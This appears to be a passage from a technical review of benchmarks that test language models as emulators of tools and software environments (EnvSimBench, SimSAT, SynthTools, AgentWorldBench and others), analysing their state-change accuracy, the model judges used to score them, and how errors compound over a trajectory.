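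The 5.93 that GPT-4o received on successful calls is harder to reconcile with the human result, because the judge was supposed to give 10 to any reasonable response. Perhaps the judge, which could see the real response, marked GPT-4o down for differing from it despite the instructions. The lack of recorded examples may also have made GPT-4o's responses worse than the ones the annotators saw. If the judge also rated some real responses and those averaged 7, the 5.93 would look much better.

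### Newer models

The MirrorAPI researchers tested only models from 2024 or early 2025 as emulators, and newer models appear to have no published scores on MirrorAPI-Bench. The closest later results are in *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used 160,000 single calls from StableToolBench's public data. It measured how often the emulated response matched the real one exactly. It also calculated a word-level F1 score, which combines the share of words in the emulated response that occur in the real one with the share of words in the real response that occur in the emulated one.

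| Emulator | Exact match (%) | Word F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.00 | 11.88 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.00 | 8.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 0.00 | 11.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 48.90 | 79.15 |

GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4o, but its responses shared fewer words with the real ones. Adding three examples to the prompt did not help (6.28). A more capable model still lacks the field names and data of a service it has never been exposed to, and F1, like BLEU, doesn't credit paraphrases.

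A model's capability matters more when the prompt contains the necessary information. On GlobeBench, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) got 25.2% of items right, and GPT-6 Astra (released that September) got 49.6%.

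## EnvSimBench: running the real tool to check state changes

A recorded response shows what a tool returned, but not how the call changed the tool's stored data. An emulator can match the recording word for word and still get that change wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore used tools they could run themselves, and compared the stored data before and after each call. Their benchmark, EnvSimBench, has 400 calls from 167 small software environments, such as a mutual fund's records and a login system for phones.

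The environments come from *EnvScaler* (2026), which automatically generates them as programs. The "real tool" in this test is therefore generated code with no counterpart outside the benchmark. If an emulator's output differs from the tool's, it is wrong about the program, but it may still match what an actual fund's software would return.

Liu and colleagues collected the calls by having GPT-4o-mini act as an agent for up to 30 steps in each of 191 environments. A Python program ran each call and saved the response and the state before and after. Each step became a separate test item. The final 400 items include 20 calls that return an error and 80 that succeed without changing the state, such as record lookups. The other 300 make 1 to 12 changes to the state, and 200 of these make 3 to 6.

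### Two scores for each call

The emulator receives the full state *s*, the call *a* and the tool's program code. It returns a predicted response *ô* and a list of changes *d*, where each change gives a place in the stored data and its new value:

(*ô*, *d*) = *f*(*s*, *a*, code(*a*)).

Running the tool gives the real response *o* and the real new state *s′*. Liu and colleagues then calculate two scores:

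- **Feedback Match** is 1 if *ô* = *o*, character for character, and 0 otherwise.
- **Config Match** is 1 if apply(*d*, *s*) = *s′*, and 0 otherwise. Here apply(*d*, *s*) is the old state with the predicted changes made to it.

Averaging over all calls gives a percentage for each score. Neither score needs a human rater or a model judge.

Suppose a shop's tool stores a cart's items and total, so removing a ribeye changes both. If the emulator returns "Item removed." and deletes the ribeye but leaves the old total, Feedback Match is 1 and Config Match is 0. Config Match would also be 0 if the emulator had changed neither.

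### Prediction errors and memory errors

At step *t*, most emulators receive only the history *h*ₜ of earlier calls and responses, not the state, so the function is *ô*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ). When such an emulator gets a response wrong, it may have tracked the state incorrectly, or it may have had the right state but worked out the call's effect incorrectly.

Saban and colleagues give a clear example from GlobeBench of a model losing track of state. One item depends on a number that earlier calls set or change 49 times but that the trajectory never prints. The correct value was 89, but Grok 4.6 arrived at 262. It applied the tool's formulas correctly to 262 and so denied a request that the tool allows.

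An EnvSimBench emulator can't make this error, because the prompt gives it the current state. If its prediction is wrong, the cause is almost always the prediction step. The exceptions are errors in values that are in neither the state nor the code, such as the time the tool runs.

The design also keeps errors from building up, since no item depends on an earlier prediction. Errors can build up quickly in a long test. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) gave four models the code of a small service, some earlier calls with their responses, and one change to the code or the stored data. The models predicted the responses to 40 further calls, and Zhang ran the service to check them. On the responses that the change affected, the models got 54.3% to 61.7% right when the prompt included the correct responses to recent calls, and 23.2% to 29.0% when it left out the correct responses to earlier calls among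 the 40.

When the models had to work from their own earlier predictions, as an emulator does in an agent test, they scored 24.8% to 33.2%. The first error came most often at the first call, and its median position was the second or third call, depending on the model. EnvSimBench scores therefore measure how well an emulator does when it starts every call with a perfect record of the state, which few emulators have in practice.

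### How accuracy changes with the number of changes

Liu and colleagues tested seven models with extended reasoning switched off: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5 (the 397-billion-parameter version), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. Most of these models now have successors.

When a call changed nothing, Config Match was between 97.5% and 100% in every group of items. These scores are weak evidence of skill, because an emulator that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100% on these items and 25% on the whole benchmark. The seven models' overall scores range from 32.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 42.3% for Qwen3.5, so more than half of each score comes from calls where the right answer was to change nothing. Zhang avoids this problem by counting only affected responses. In CTE-Bench, ignoring the change gives the right response to 75.7% of all calls, but to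 none of the affected ones.

Feedback Match is the harder test for calls that change nothing. When these calls succeeded, scores ranged from 62.5% to 85%, even though the prompt contained all the stored data. Some misses are only differences in format.

For calls that change the state, the table gives the range of Config Match across the seven models. The last two columns give results on a larger set that Liu and colleagues synthesised, with 100 items for each number of state changes.

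| Changes | Items in benchmark | Range (%) | Range, larger set (%) | Mean, larger set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36–72 | 53–81 | 68 |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28 | 22–39 | 35 |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36 | 0–30 | 23 |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30 | 11–19 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4 | 1–6 | 4 |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8 | 3–9 | 6 |
| 7 | 16 | 6–50 | 6–24 | 19 |
| 8 to 12 | 34 | 3–21 | 0–6 | 4 |

The benchmark's groups are small, especially at the bottom of the table. Only four items have 12 changes, so each success adds 25 percentage points to the score. At seven changes, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 50% by getting 8 of 16 items right, but it scored 19% on the larger set.

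The larger set leaves little doubt about the overall decline. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% interval for accuracy is 72% to 88% on items with one change and 1.8% to 10.2% on items with five. DeepSeek-V3.2 got none of the 100 items with 12 changes right, for which Liu and colleagues' method gives an interval of 0 to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0 to 3.7%.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) had already reported weak results on actions that change something. In text-based games, GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of at most 59.9% of moves like these.

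Liu and colleagues call the decline a "state-change cliff" and interpret it as a threshold beyond which models can no longer track changes. Much of the decline would happen without any threshold, because Config Match requires every change to be right. If a model got each change right 68% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *k* changes right would be 0.68ᵏ, or about 46% for two changes, 31% for three, 21% for four and 15% for five. The actual means on the larger set are 35%, 23%, 16% and 4%, respectively.

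Only the drop at five changes is much steeper than this simple model predicts. One reason may be that many models returned an empty list for calls with five or more changes, rather than a partly correct one.

### Why seven changes can be easier than five

Config Match partly recovers at seven changes because some calls make the same change many times. In one item, a call blocks out a rental property from 1 to 10 May 2025. The tool adds ten records with the same content, one for each day. Six models predicted all ten correctly. In another item, a call overwrites ten fields of a single reservation. The call's arguments contain all the new values, so the emulator only has to copy them.

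Liu and colleagues examined the 15 items with seven or more changes that at least one model got right. All 15 were repetitive, nearly all in one of these two ways. They don't report how many of the 35 items that every model failed were also repetitive, so it isn't clear how much easier repetitive calls are.

The recovery at seven also appears in the larger set, so it isn't just chance in a sample of 16 items. Perhaps many calls block out a week and so create seven records.

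The number of changes is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger set doesn't separate the number of changes from the kind of change, the tool's logic, or values that depend on when the tool runs.

### A one-time password, field by field

`verify_otp` checks a one-time password, the short code a phone user enters to log in. A successful check changes five pieces of data. All seven models failed Config Match on this item, but their predictions differed widely.

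| Data the call changes | Models that got it right |
|---|---|
| Flag showing successful verification | Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Time of the last verification | None |
| Data on the attempt | All except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Flag showing that the password has been used | All except GPT-5.4 |
| Session data | All except MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4 |

GPT-5.4 predicted no changes at all, and its response was wrong too. The other six models returned exactly the right response.

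Qwen3.5 came closest. It identified all five places in the data and got four of the values right. The fifth value was the time, which the tool stores as a count of seconds. Qwen3.5 predicted 1774167900.0, about 34 seconds later than the 1774167865.92 the program had recorded. No model could have known the exact time from the prompt, so even one that read the code perfectly would have scored 0 on this item.

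Config Match gives Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4 the same score here, although Qwen3.5's prediction would be good enough for most tests. A score with partial credit would distinguish between them. In CTE-Bench, Zhang also reports the share of individual fields that a model gets right. On affected responses, this share is 9 to 11 points higher than the exact score for three of the four models.

### What models leave out and make up

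Models often omit side effects. In failures with three or more changes, they left out an addition in 68% to 79% of the cases where the real call added something new to the stored data. They omitted changes to existing data much less often. The log entry for returned equipment is an example of an addition. The call doesn't mention it, so an emulator can find it only by reading the code.

The same call shows how models can rely on general knowledge instead of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7 all gave the returned equipment the same plausible status, which does not appear in the code. GPT-5.4 was the only model to get all four changes to existing data right, and it also created a log entry. It still failed because the program generates the entry's identifier when it runs, so GPT-5.4 had to make one up.

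Models also applied rules that the program doesn't have. One call submits three wildlife sightings, and the program accepts them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although their timestamps are more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 accepted the sightings but got some of the details wrong.

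Three models rejected a valid call to complete a task, each with a different invented error. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that the task did not exist. Liu and colleagues give no overall rate for invented rules or for values that come from general knowledge.

### A correct response over a wrong state

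With five state changes, GLM-5 got 90% of responses right but only 2% of states. Responses are often easier because the tool's code contains most of their text. For example, a tool that completes a task might return a fixed sentence with the task's number inserted. An emulator can copy that sentence without working out how the data changes.

Liu and colleagues counted how often a model gave a correct response but a wrong state. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they report that this happened in 50% to 64% of the Config Match failures with three or more state changes. Their more detailed tables imply a higher range, roughly 60% to 75%. In these cases the agent receives exactly what the real tool would have returned.

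If the emulator keeps a record of the state, a later call will read the wrong data from it, and a test that grades the agent on the final state may fail an agent that did everything right. An emulator that works only from the history never writes out the state, so it has no stored log entry to get wrong. If the agent asks for the log later, the emulator has to infer from the earlier calls that an entry should exist. EnvSimBench doesn't test how often it would succeed.

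A larger model may write better responses without tracking the state any better. Liu and colleagues also tested smaller versions of Qwen3.5. Feedback Match rose from 2.3% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 62.8% for the 27-billion one, while Config Match fell from 35.0% to 29.5%.

A judge that reads only the trajectory would miss many of these errors. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model emulated tools from the EnvScaler collection, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded 100 trajectories. The average grades were 4.82 out of 5 for tool responses and 4.72 for internal consistency. These high grades are compatible with the low Config Match scores.

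Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had fewer hidden errors, mainly because their responses often left out the wrapper around the message and so failed Feedback Match. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer emulators, because testers can treat a mismatch as a warning. But on calls that return an error, Claude's responses matched only 15% of the time while its states were all correct, so a missing wrapper does not reliably indicate a wrong state.

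### Do unknowable values explain the failures?

The exact time in `verify_otp` and the identifier of the equipment log are runtime values, which the program generates when it runs. Liu and colleagues found runtime values in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, depending on the model. Exact matching counts these predictions as wrong even if the rest is correct.

Runtime values don't account for most of the failures, though. GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 calls with three or more changes, and about 57 of those failures involved a runtime value. Leaving out those 57 calls raises its Config Match only from 19% to 25%. Keeping the calls but ignoring their runtime values would raise it to 42% at most, and only if GPT-5.4 got everything else in them right. For DeepSeek-V3.2, leaving out such calls raises the score from 8% to 10%, and ignoring the runtime values would raise it to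 30% at most.

Runtime values may still distort the pattern across the table. For example, completing a task makes two changes, because the tool sets the status to "completed" and records the time. No emulator can pass that item. If many two-change calls work this way, that would help explain why scores are lower at two changes than at three. Both `verify_otp` and the equipment return make five changes, so the very low scores at five may have a similar cause. Liu and colleagues don't break down runtime values by the number of changes.

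One fix would be to put the current time in the prompt. Another would be to run each call twice from the same state and ignore any field that differs between the runs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* requires only that timestamps have a valid format and range, so Qwen3.5's prediction for the password check would pass under its rule. CTE-Bench and GlobeBench avoid most of the problem by using only calls that give the same result every time.

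### Results with reasoning switched on

Extended reasoning should help models trace code step by step, so the main results might have understated the models' ability. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning turned on. The table covers the 300 calls that change the state.

| Model | Config Match, off (%) | Config Match, on (%) | Feedback Match, off (%) | Feedback Match, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
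| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 75.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7 | 24.0 | 72.7 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 60.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 81.7 | 80.7 |

Turning reasoning on largely fixed Claude's format problem and nearly doubled DeepSeek's Config Match, but otherwise the state predictions hardly improved. Overall Config Match, which includes calls that change nothing, ranged from 39.0% to 43.5%. Turning reasoning off therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores.

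DeepSeek's gain weakens one of Liu and colleagues' conclusions. They cite its low score and its competitive results on reasoning benchmarks as evidence that emulating an environment is a separate ability from general reasoning. But with reasoning on, DeepSeek scores less than one point behind Claude.

Zhang found that reasoning had a much larger effect in CTE-Bench. With correct earlier responses in the prompt, it raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on affected responses from 62.3% to 81.1%. The two tests differ in that Zhang used a newer DeepSeek model, scored only responses, and chose services with no unpredictable values.

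It is also odd that seven quite different models all scored between 19.0% and 24.7% on EnvSimBench with reasoning on. This suggests that something in the items themselves makes them hard in a way that more reasoning can't fix. More values may be unpredictable than the 23% to 28% figure implies, or the generated programs may store data in ways that are hard to anticipate. Running each program twice would show whether there are more unpredictable values.

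GlobeBench offers some independent evidence, since it uses newer models at high reasoning settings and checks that each correct answer is reproducible. Average accuracy was 43.5% when a call changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in the call, and 5.1% when it also changed things the call did not name. This fits the results from EnvSimBench, where models often omitted side effects.

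Saban and colleagues caution that the comparison mixes several causes. Of the 977 items with unnamed changes, 945 are long audits in which the facts needed may be hundreds of turns back and a single wrong value fails the whole answer. GPT-6 Astra got 34.3% of the 977 items right and the next best model got 8.4%, so the low average is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

### A small model trained to predict state changes

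Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 calls from environments outside the benchmark. It reached 45.3% Config Match overall, against 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, a lead of 12 items out of 400. The best large model with reasoning on reached 43.5%, which is only 7 items behind, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The small model outscored all seven large ones on calls with one to four changes. At four changes, for example, it scored 40%, and the best large model scored 30% without reasoning. The small model scored only 2% at five changes and 12% at seven or more, where six of the seven large models scored higher.

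Another version, trained only on calls that change the state, had a higher Config Match of 47.5%. But its Feedback Match was 0% on calls that return an error or change nothing, because its training data included no such calls. An agent using that emulator would get a wrong response every time it looked something up.

To test whether the small trained model was useful in practice, Liu and colleagues used it in EnvScaler's pipeline in place of a group of large models. The pipeline generates environments and keeps those that reach a pass accuracy of 0.85. With the small model, 204 environments passed, compared with 191 for the large models, and the cost fell by more than 90%.

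The saving is large, but the 13 extra environments are weak evidence of better emulation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is circular because the pipeline's quality filter overlaps with the distribution of the model's training data. More environments may have passed because they resembled that data. A more lenient filter would also let more through, so an independent check would be needed to show that the 204 environments are good.

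## SimSAT: a model judge checks 26,716 emulated responses

SimSAT, the Apple pipeline behind the food-delivery cart, produces training data for agents. One model invents tasks, an agent attempts them, and an emulator writes every tool response. Most of the tools exist only as specifications, so researchers can't run them to find out what they should have returned, as Liu and colleagues could with theirs. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) first described the pipeline in July as ESAT, in *Environment-free Synthetic Data Generation for API-Calling Agents*. They renamed it SimSAT in the September version, *Simulate to Generalize*.

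Some of the specifications come from AppWorld, whose tools do run. But the emulator makes up the user's data, so AppWorld can't supply a reference response for a playlist or a bank balance that exists only in the emulator's earlier output.

### The checks during generation

An ordinary program first checks the arguments of each call. It rejects calls with unknown arguments, missing required arguments, wrong types, numbers or lengths out of bounds, values outside a fixed list, or malformed email addresses. Like many real servers, it accepts the text "42" where the specification calls for an integer. If a check fails, the program returns an error without passing the call to the emulator, so the same mistake always produces the same message.

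If the arguments pass, the emulator writes a response. The response passes schema validation if it fits the documented format for either success or failure.

If a call only looks something up (a read), the response then goes to a model judge. The judge receives the candidate response and everything the emulator received, and returns a verdict, a list of problems and suggested fixes.

After a rejection, the emulator gets its response back with the errors or the judge's comments and tries again. Format errors and errors of meaning have separate limits on the number of attempts. Once the emulator reaches either limit, the pipeline abandons the whole trajectory.

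The judge doesn't check writes, the calls that change data. Lee and colleagues argue that a write usually returns a simple acknowledgement, so the schema check catches any error in it, and that judging writes would double the model cost of those calls for little gain. Their own specifications don't fully support this. The tool for liking a bank transaction returns a single text message for both success and failure, so the schema check can't detect a false report of success. The call that removed the ribeye from the cart also returned a new total, and a wrong total would have passed the schema check.

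The judge can also miss an error because it and the emulator lack the same information. Both receive only the earlier calls to the same app, which keeps the prompt short. If a contacts app gives a friend's email address and a payment app later gives a different one, neither model has both addresses in its prompt. In the July version, 83% of the trajectories built on invented apps avoid this problem because they use only one app.

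The July version also reports how often these checks led to a retry or a failure:

| Source of the specifications | Emulated calls | Calls retried | Tasks attempted | Emulator failures | Trajectories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 245,762 | 6.1% | 14,361 | 2,273 | 9,352 |
| 52 invented apps | 154,317 | 3.9% | 10,509 | 1,201 | 6,265 |
| OfficeBench, a test of office tasks | 12,084 | 7.6% | 3,465 | 151 | 1,711 |

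In the first two rows, most emulator failures were timeouts, which happened when the agent's code made too many calls in one step. The failures in these rows are therefore a poor measure of how often the emulator ran out of retries.

The low retry rates could mean that the emulator usually gets a response right the first time, as Lee and colleagues infer, or that the judge is lenient. On AppWorld's tools, the checks sent back 6.1% of calls. When GPT-5.1 later judged about 27,000 responses that had passed, it rejected 6.3% of them. The samples differ, but by GPT-5.1's standard the checks seem to have missed about as many bad responses as they caught.

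One reason may be that GLM-5.1 both wrote and judged the responses. It also did badly at a related job, choosing which finished trajectories to keep for training. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 58.5% of AppWorld's normal test tasks after training on trajectories that GLM-5.1 chose, 61.4% after training on unfiltered data, and 64.9% after training on trajectories that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose.

### The six rules

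The emulator and its judge work from the same six rules:

1. **User data.** The person in the profile is the logged-in user, and any personal details in a response must match that profile.
2. **Format.** A valid call gets a response in the documented format, with new values in place of the specification's samples. A call that is invalid, or that the history rules out, gets an error message.
3. **Lists.** The number of entries should fit the requested page size and the history. Pages after the second should be empty unless the history indicates that more items exist.
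4. **Consistency.** A response must agree with earlier ones and reflect any changes since. A like raises the count of likes, and a deleted item stays deleted.
5. **Realism.** Identifiers must be unique, past events must come before the current time, and numbers must stay in range.
6. **Diversity.** Lists must mix entries that matter to the task with entries that don't.

The judge's verdict can depend heavily on how it interprets the rules for lists. In one trajectory that Lee and colleagues print, the agent requests a user's liked albums ten at a time and collects 46. No earlier response gives the total, so a strict judge could reject the third, fourth and fifth pages. A lenient judge could accept them, because a full page suggests that more albums follow. A real user could easily have 46 liked albums, and the agent completed its task.

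### Reads that depend on an earlier write

Lee and colleagues also had a model judge check 26,716 responses after generation, and it accepted 96.0% of them. It accepted only 416 (88.7%) of the 469 responses to reads that depend on an earlier write, such as viewing the cart after removing something. In the July version, which used GPT-5.1 as the judge, the overall acceptance rate was 93.7% for about 27,000 responses.

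The second figure has little effect on the first because reads after a write make up only 1.8% of the sample. The judge accepted about 25,230 of the other 26,247 responses, or 96.1%. The overall rate would have been 94.4% if it had rejected all 469 reads after a write, and 96.2% if it had accepted them all. An emulator whose reads never reflected earlier writes would therefore score less than two points below one whose reads always did.

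The error rate on these reads is 11.3%, nearly three times the 3.9% elsewhere. The sample is large enough to make that difference convincing, since the 95% Wilson interval for the validity rate is 85.5% to 91.3%. The judge used during generation checks all reads, so it had passed all 53 of the rejected responses.

Such reads are probably rare, because the agent's instructions are to do what the task requires and nothing more, and a later filter penalises redundant calls. An agent that has just sent a payment seldom looks it up to make sure, so there is usually no response that would show whether the emulator had lost track of it.

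A read after a write may also be easy to get right. In another printed trajectory, the agent withdraws $50 and then checks the account balance for the first time. The emulator returns $125, but it could have returned almost any amount, because no earlier response had given a balance. If some of the 469 reads are like this one, the validity rate is lower on the reads where an earlier write determines the answer.

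The sample also contains only successful trajectories. If an emulator's response ignores an earlier deletion, the agent may fail as a result, and the pipeline then discards the trajectory. So 96.0% is a fair figure for the data that Lee and colleagues train on, but the rate for everything the emulator wrote is probably lower. Someone testing agents would also need the rate for failed trajectories to know how often the emulator caused the failure.

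In the July version, GPT-5.1 also rejected longer responses more often. It rejected 2% to 3% of responses shorter than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 8% of those between 500 and 1,000, 18% of those between 1,000 and 2,000, and 23% of longer ones. The length of the emulator's prompt made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that a stronger model would write long responses more consistently.

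### How errors add up over a trajectory

The successful trajectories average about 26.7 calls. If errors were independent, the share of trajectories free of them would be

0.96^26.7 ≈ 0.34.

That is about a third. At the July version's 93.7%, it would be 18%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, and clustering would leave more trajectories without any. If 96.0% of responses are valid, about 1,070 are invalid, across roughly 1,000 trajectories. If those errors came in about 356 randomly scattered bursts of three, around 70% of trajectories would have none. With the most extreme clustering, 40 trajectories would contain all the errors and 96% would have none. The overall rate is also consistent with errors being spread more evenly than chance, with at least one in every trajectory.

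Differences in trajectory length have a similar effect. Suppose half the trajectories have 10 calls and the other half have 43.4, so the average is still 26.7. If errors were independent, 66% of the short trajectories and 17% of the long ones would be clean, or 42% overall.

Failures are likely to cluster in certain tasks, because some tasks need many long lists and long responses fail more often. One mistake can also lead to others. For example, an emulator that fails to account for a song's removal from a playlist can then give the wrong number of songs, total length and next track.

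However, a judge may not count those later mistakes, because it compares each response with a history that now includes the false response. If the emulator keeps repeating a wrong balance, each repetition looks consistent. The count of invalid responses is then low, even though the agent works with the wrong balance for the rest of the task.

Averages over whole conversations have the same weakness as averages over calls. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* reports a mean score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding hallucination in tool calls, across 49,331 conversations. That mean could come from 3.4% of conversations scoring 0 and the rest 10, in which case almost all are clean, or from 34% scoring 9 and the rest 10, in which case about a third have some defect. Publishing the share of trajectories with no invalid response would resolve this ambiguity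 for either dataset.

### The human check on the judge of task success

Lee and colleagues had people check a different model judge, the one that decides whether the agent solved its task. This judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives several verdicts on each finished task, and the pipeline keeps the trajectory if most of them are positive. The researchers drew 100 trajectories that the judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and human annotators graded all 200 by the same criteria. The annotators disagreed with the judge on 8 of the accepted trajectories and 2 of the rejected ones, an overall agreement of 95%.

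Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the annotators accepted trajectories at their usual rates but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge accepted 50% of the sample and the annotators accepted 47%, so *p*ₑ = 0.50 × 0.47 + 0.50 × 0.53 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

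The even split between accepted and rejected trajectories makes the judge look somewhat better than it would in use. On the AppWorld data in the July version, the judge accepted 82% of finished trajectories. With that mix and the same rates of disagreement, agreement would be 93% and kappa about 0.80, which is still good.

The same judge also did well in the real AppWorld environment, where a program can verify success. Lee and colleagues had it grade 720 trajectories, and 95.2% of those it accepted were correct. When they ran the same agent eight times on each of the same 90 tasks to collect training data, 634 of the 720 attempts succeeded, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 88% of the time.

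None of this validates the 96.0%. The annotators judged whether the agent read the documentation, took its values from earlier outputs, went through every page of a list and avoided duplicate calls. The judge's instructions also warn that the outputs may be synthetic and tell it to focus on the agent's logic. If the salmon came back into the cart and the agent sensibly removed it again, an annotator could well have passed the trajectory.

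For the check on single responses, Lee and colleagues repeated the July analysis with a second frontier model and found similar trends. They considered a large human evaluation too slow and expensive. A small one would still have helped, especially on the 469 reads, because two models can agree when both overlook the same kind of error.

### An emulator without history

Lee and colleagues also removed the history from the emulator's prompt, so the emulator had to respond to each call as if it were the first. Agents trained on the resulting data did worse than agents trained on the normal data in all 28 comparisons, which is some indirect evidence that consistency matters.

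If the history made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 2²⁸, or about 1 in 270 million. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because several can share the same training data, but chance is still a poor explanation.

It is less clear which kind of consistency made the difference. Without the history, an emulator has no record of earlier writes or of what it returned for earlier reads. The second page of a list may repeat the first, and a song's artist may change between two calls. Since so few reads depend on a write, these inconsistencies between reads may account for much of the effect.

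Training results are also a lenient test of individual responses, because the model learns to predict the agent's reasoning and calls, not the tool's responses. A trajectory in which the agent adds up a cart correctly is a good training example even if the emulator got a price wrong. There was also much more emulated data than real data. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 64.9% of AppWorld's normal test tasks after training on 15,617 emulated trajectories, and 55.7% after training on the 634 successful trajectories from the real environment.

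### SynthTools: checking single responses by hand

In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) did have people check individual responses. They generated about 5,900 invented tools in 100 fields, from financial trading to customer support. Their emulator receives the tool's specification and, where needed, a written description of the current state, such as a shop's customers, orders and return policies.

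The researchers tested it with malformed calls, calls that break one of the tool's rules, valid calls that need invented data, and valid calls whose answer is in the state. A program could grade the last kind, and people graded the rest.

| Test | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First three kinds of call, graded by hand | 200 | 94% |
| Answer already in the state, graded by a program | 498 | 98% |
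| Tools from ACEBench, compared with working code | 161 | 94% |

The paper combines the first two rows into an accuracy of 97%, but for 71% of those responses the emulator only had to use information in its prompt. The hand-graded 94% is a better guide to accuracy on the rest, though a human grader can miss a wrong value that takes a calculation to check, such as the output of a tool that prices stock options.

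ACEBench is a set of tests whose tools are working programs, so it provides reference responses. The emulator matched 151 of the 161. Castellani and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to the order in which a tool runs its checks. In their example, the emulator reported that the sender or receiver of a message didn't exist, while the real program reported a full inbox. An agent would respond to the first error by looking for another recipient and to the second by deleting old messages.

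They then built a model judge and tested it on 698 responses with known labels. The paper reports 680 correct judgments and 99% accuracy, but 680 of 698 is 97%. It also reports three errors on the 200 hand-checked cases and six on the others, which would make 689 correct, or 99%. By either count, the judge never accepted a wrong response. However, many of the wrong responses were made deliberately, and the researchers had refined the judge on similar hand-made cases. Errors that an emulator makes on its own may be harder to spot.

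With this judge, the researchers could check many more responses. It accepted 3,109 of 3,324 (94%), from 352 tools that each received 8 to 10 calls. Castellani and colleagues conclude that the errors are concentrated in a few tools that are hard to emulate. Their figures show little sign of this:

| Errors per tool | Observed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 53% |
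| 1 | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 or more | 3% | 2% |

The last column assumes the same error rate, 6.5%, for every tool and an average of 9.4 calls. Discarding the worst tools would remove some errors, but most errors come from tools with only one or two. Each test call is also separate from the others, so this near-independence doesn't show how errors would cluster within a trajectory.

A revised version of the paper repeats the 94% but adds a breakdown with a lower overall rate of 86.2%. The emulator was right on 95.9% of malformed calls, largely because a program now handles them. It was right on 83.6% of calls that break a rule and 82.5% of valid calls. Castellani and colleagues attribute the errors on valid calls mainly to specifications that don't cover some case, so the emulator has to invent the tool's behaviour.

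In 58.3% of the mistakes, the emulator returned an error for a valid call. In 31.5% it returned the right status but the wrong content, and in 10.0% it missed a real violation. Castellani and colleagues consider this mix favourable because a false rejection triggers a retry, whereas a false success would enter the data unnoticed. This benefit depends on the judge catching the false rejection, because otherwise the agent learns that a correct call was wrong.

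In the revised pipeline, creating and auditing one environment takes about 977,000 tokens, and the audit uses 97% of them.

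## AgentWorldBench: scoring emulated outputs against real observations

In AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen team introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the judge receives both the emulated output and the real one, whereas SimSAT's judge had to decide whether a response was right without knowing what a real tool would have returned. Each of AgentWorldBench's 2,170 items is one turn from an agent's run in a real environment. The emulator receives the history up to that turn and the agent's next action, and predicts what the environment returned.

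| Domain | Agent's action | Output to predict | Share of items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | Structured call to a service | Tool's response | 13.2 |
| Search | Query or page request | Search results or page text | 21.1 |
| Terminal | Typed commands | Terminal output | 16.3 |
| Software engineering | Reading, editing and running code | File contents, changes or program output | 21.8 |
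| Android | Taps, swipes and typing | Screen contents | 9.2 |
| Web | Clicks, typing and navigation | Page contents | 9.2 |
| Desktop | Mouse and keyboard | Window contents | 9.2 |

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The MCP domain is the closest to the tools that StableToolBench and SimSAT emulate. In the last three domains, the output is a text description of the screen, not an image.

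The Qwen team ran Claude and Qwen models as agents on tasks from nine benchmarks and recorded what the environments returned. From each run in the first four domains, they took the first turn, the last turn and three in between. In the screen-based domains, they favoured harder turns, because the result of typing into a text box is easy to predict. They then kept a random half of all the turns. As in EnvSimBench, the emulator always starts from the true history.

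### Five marks for each output

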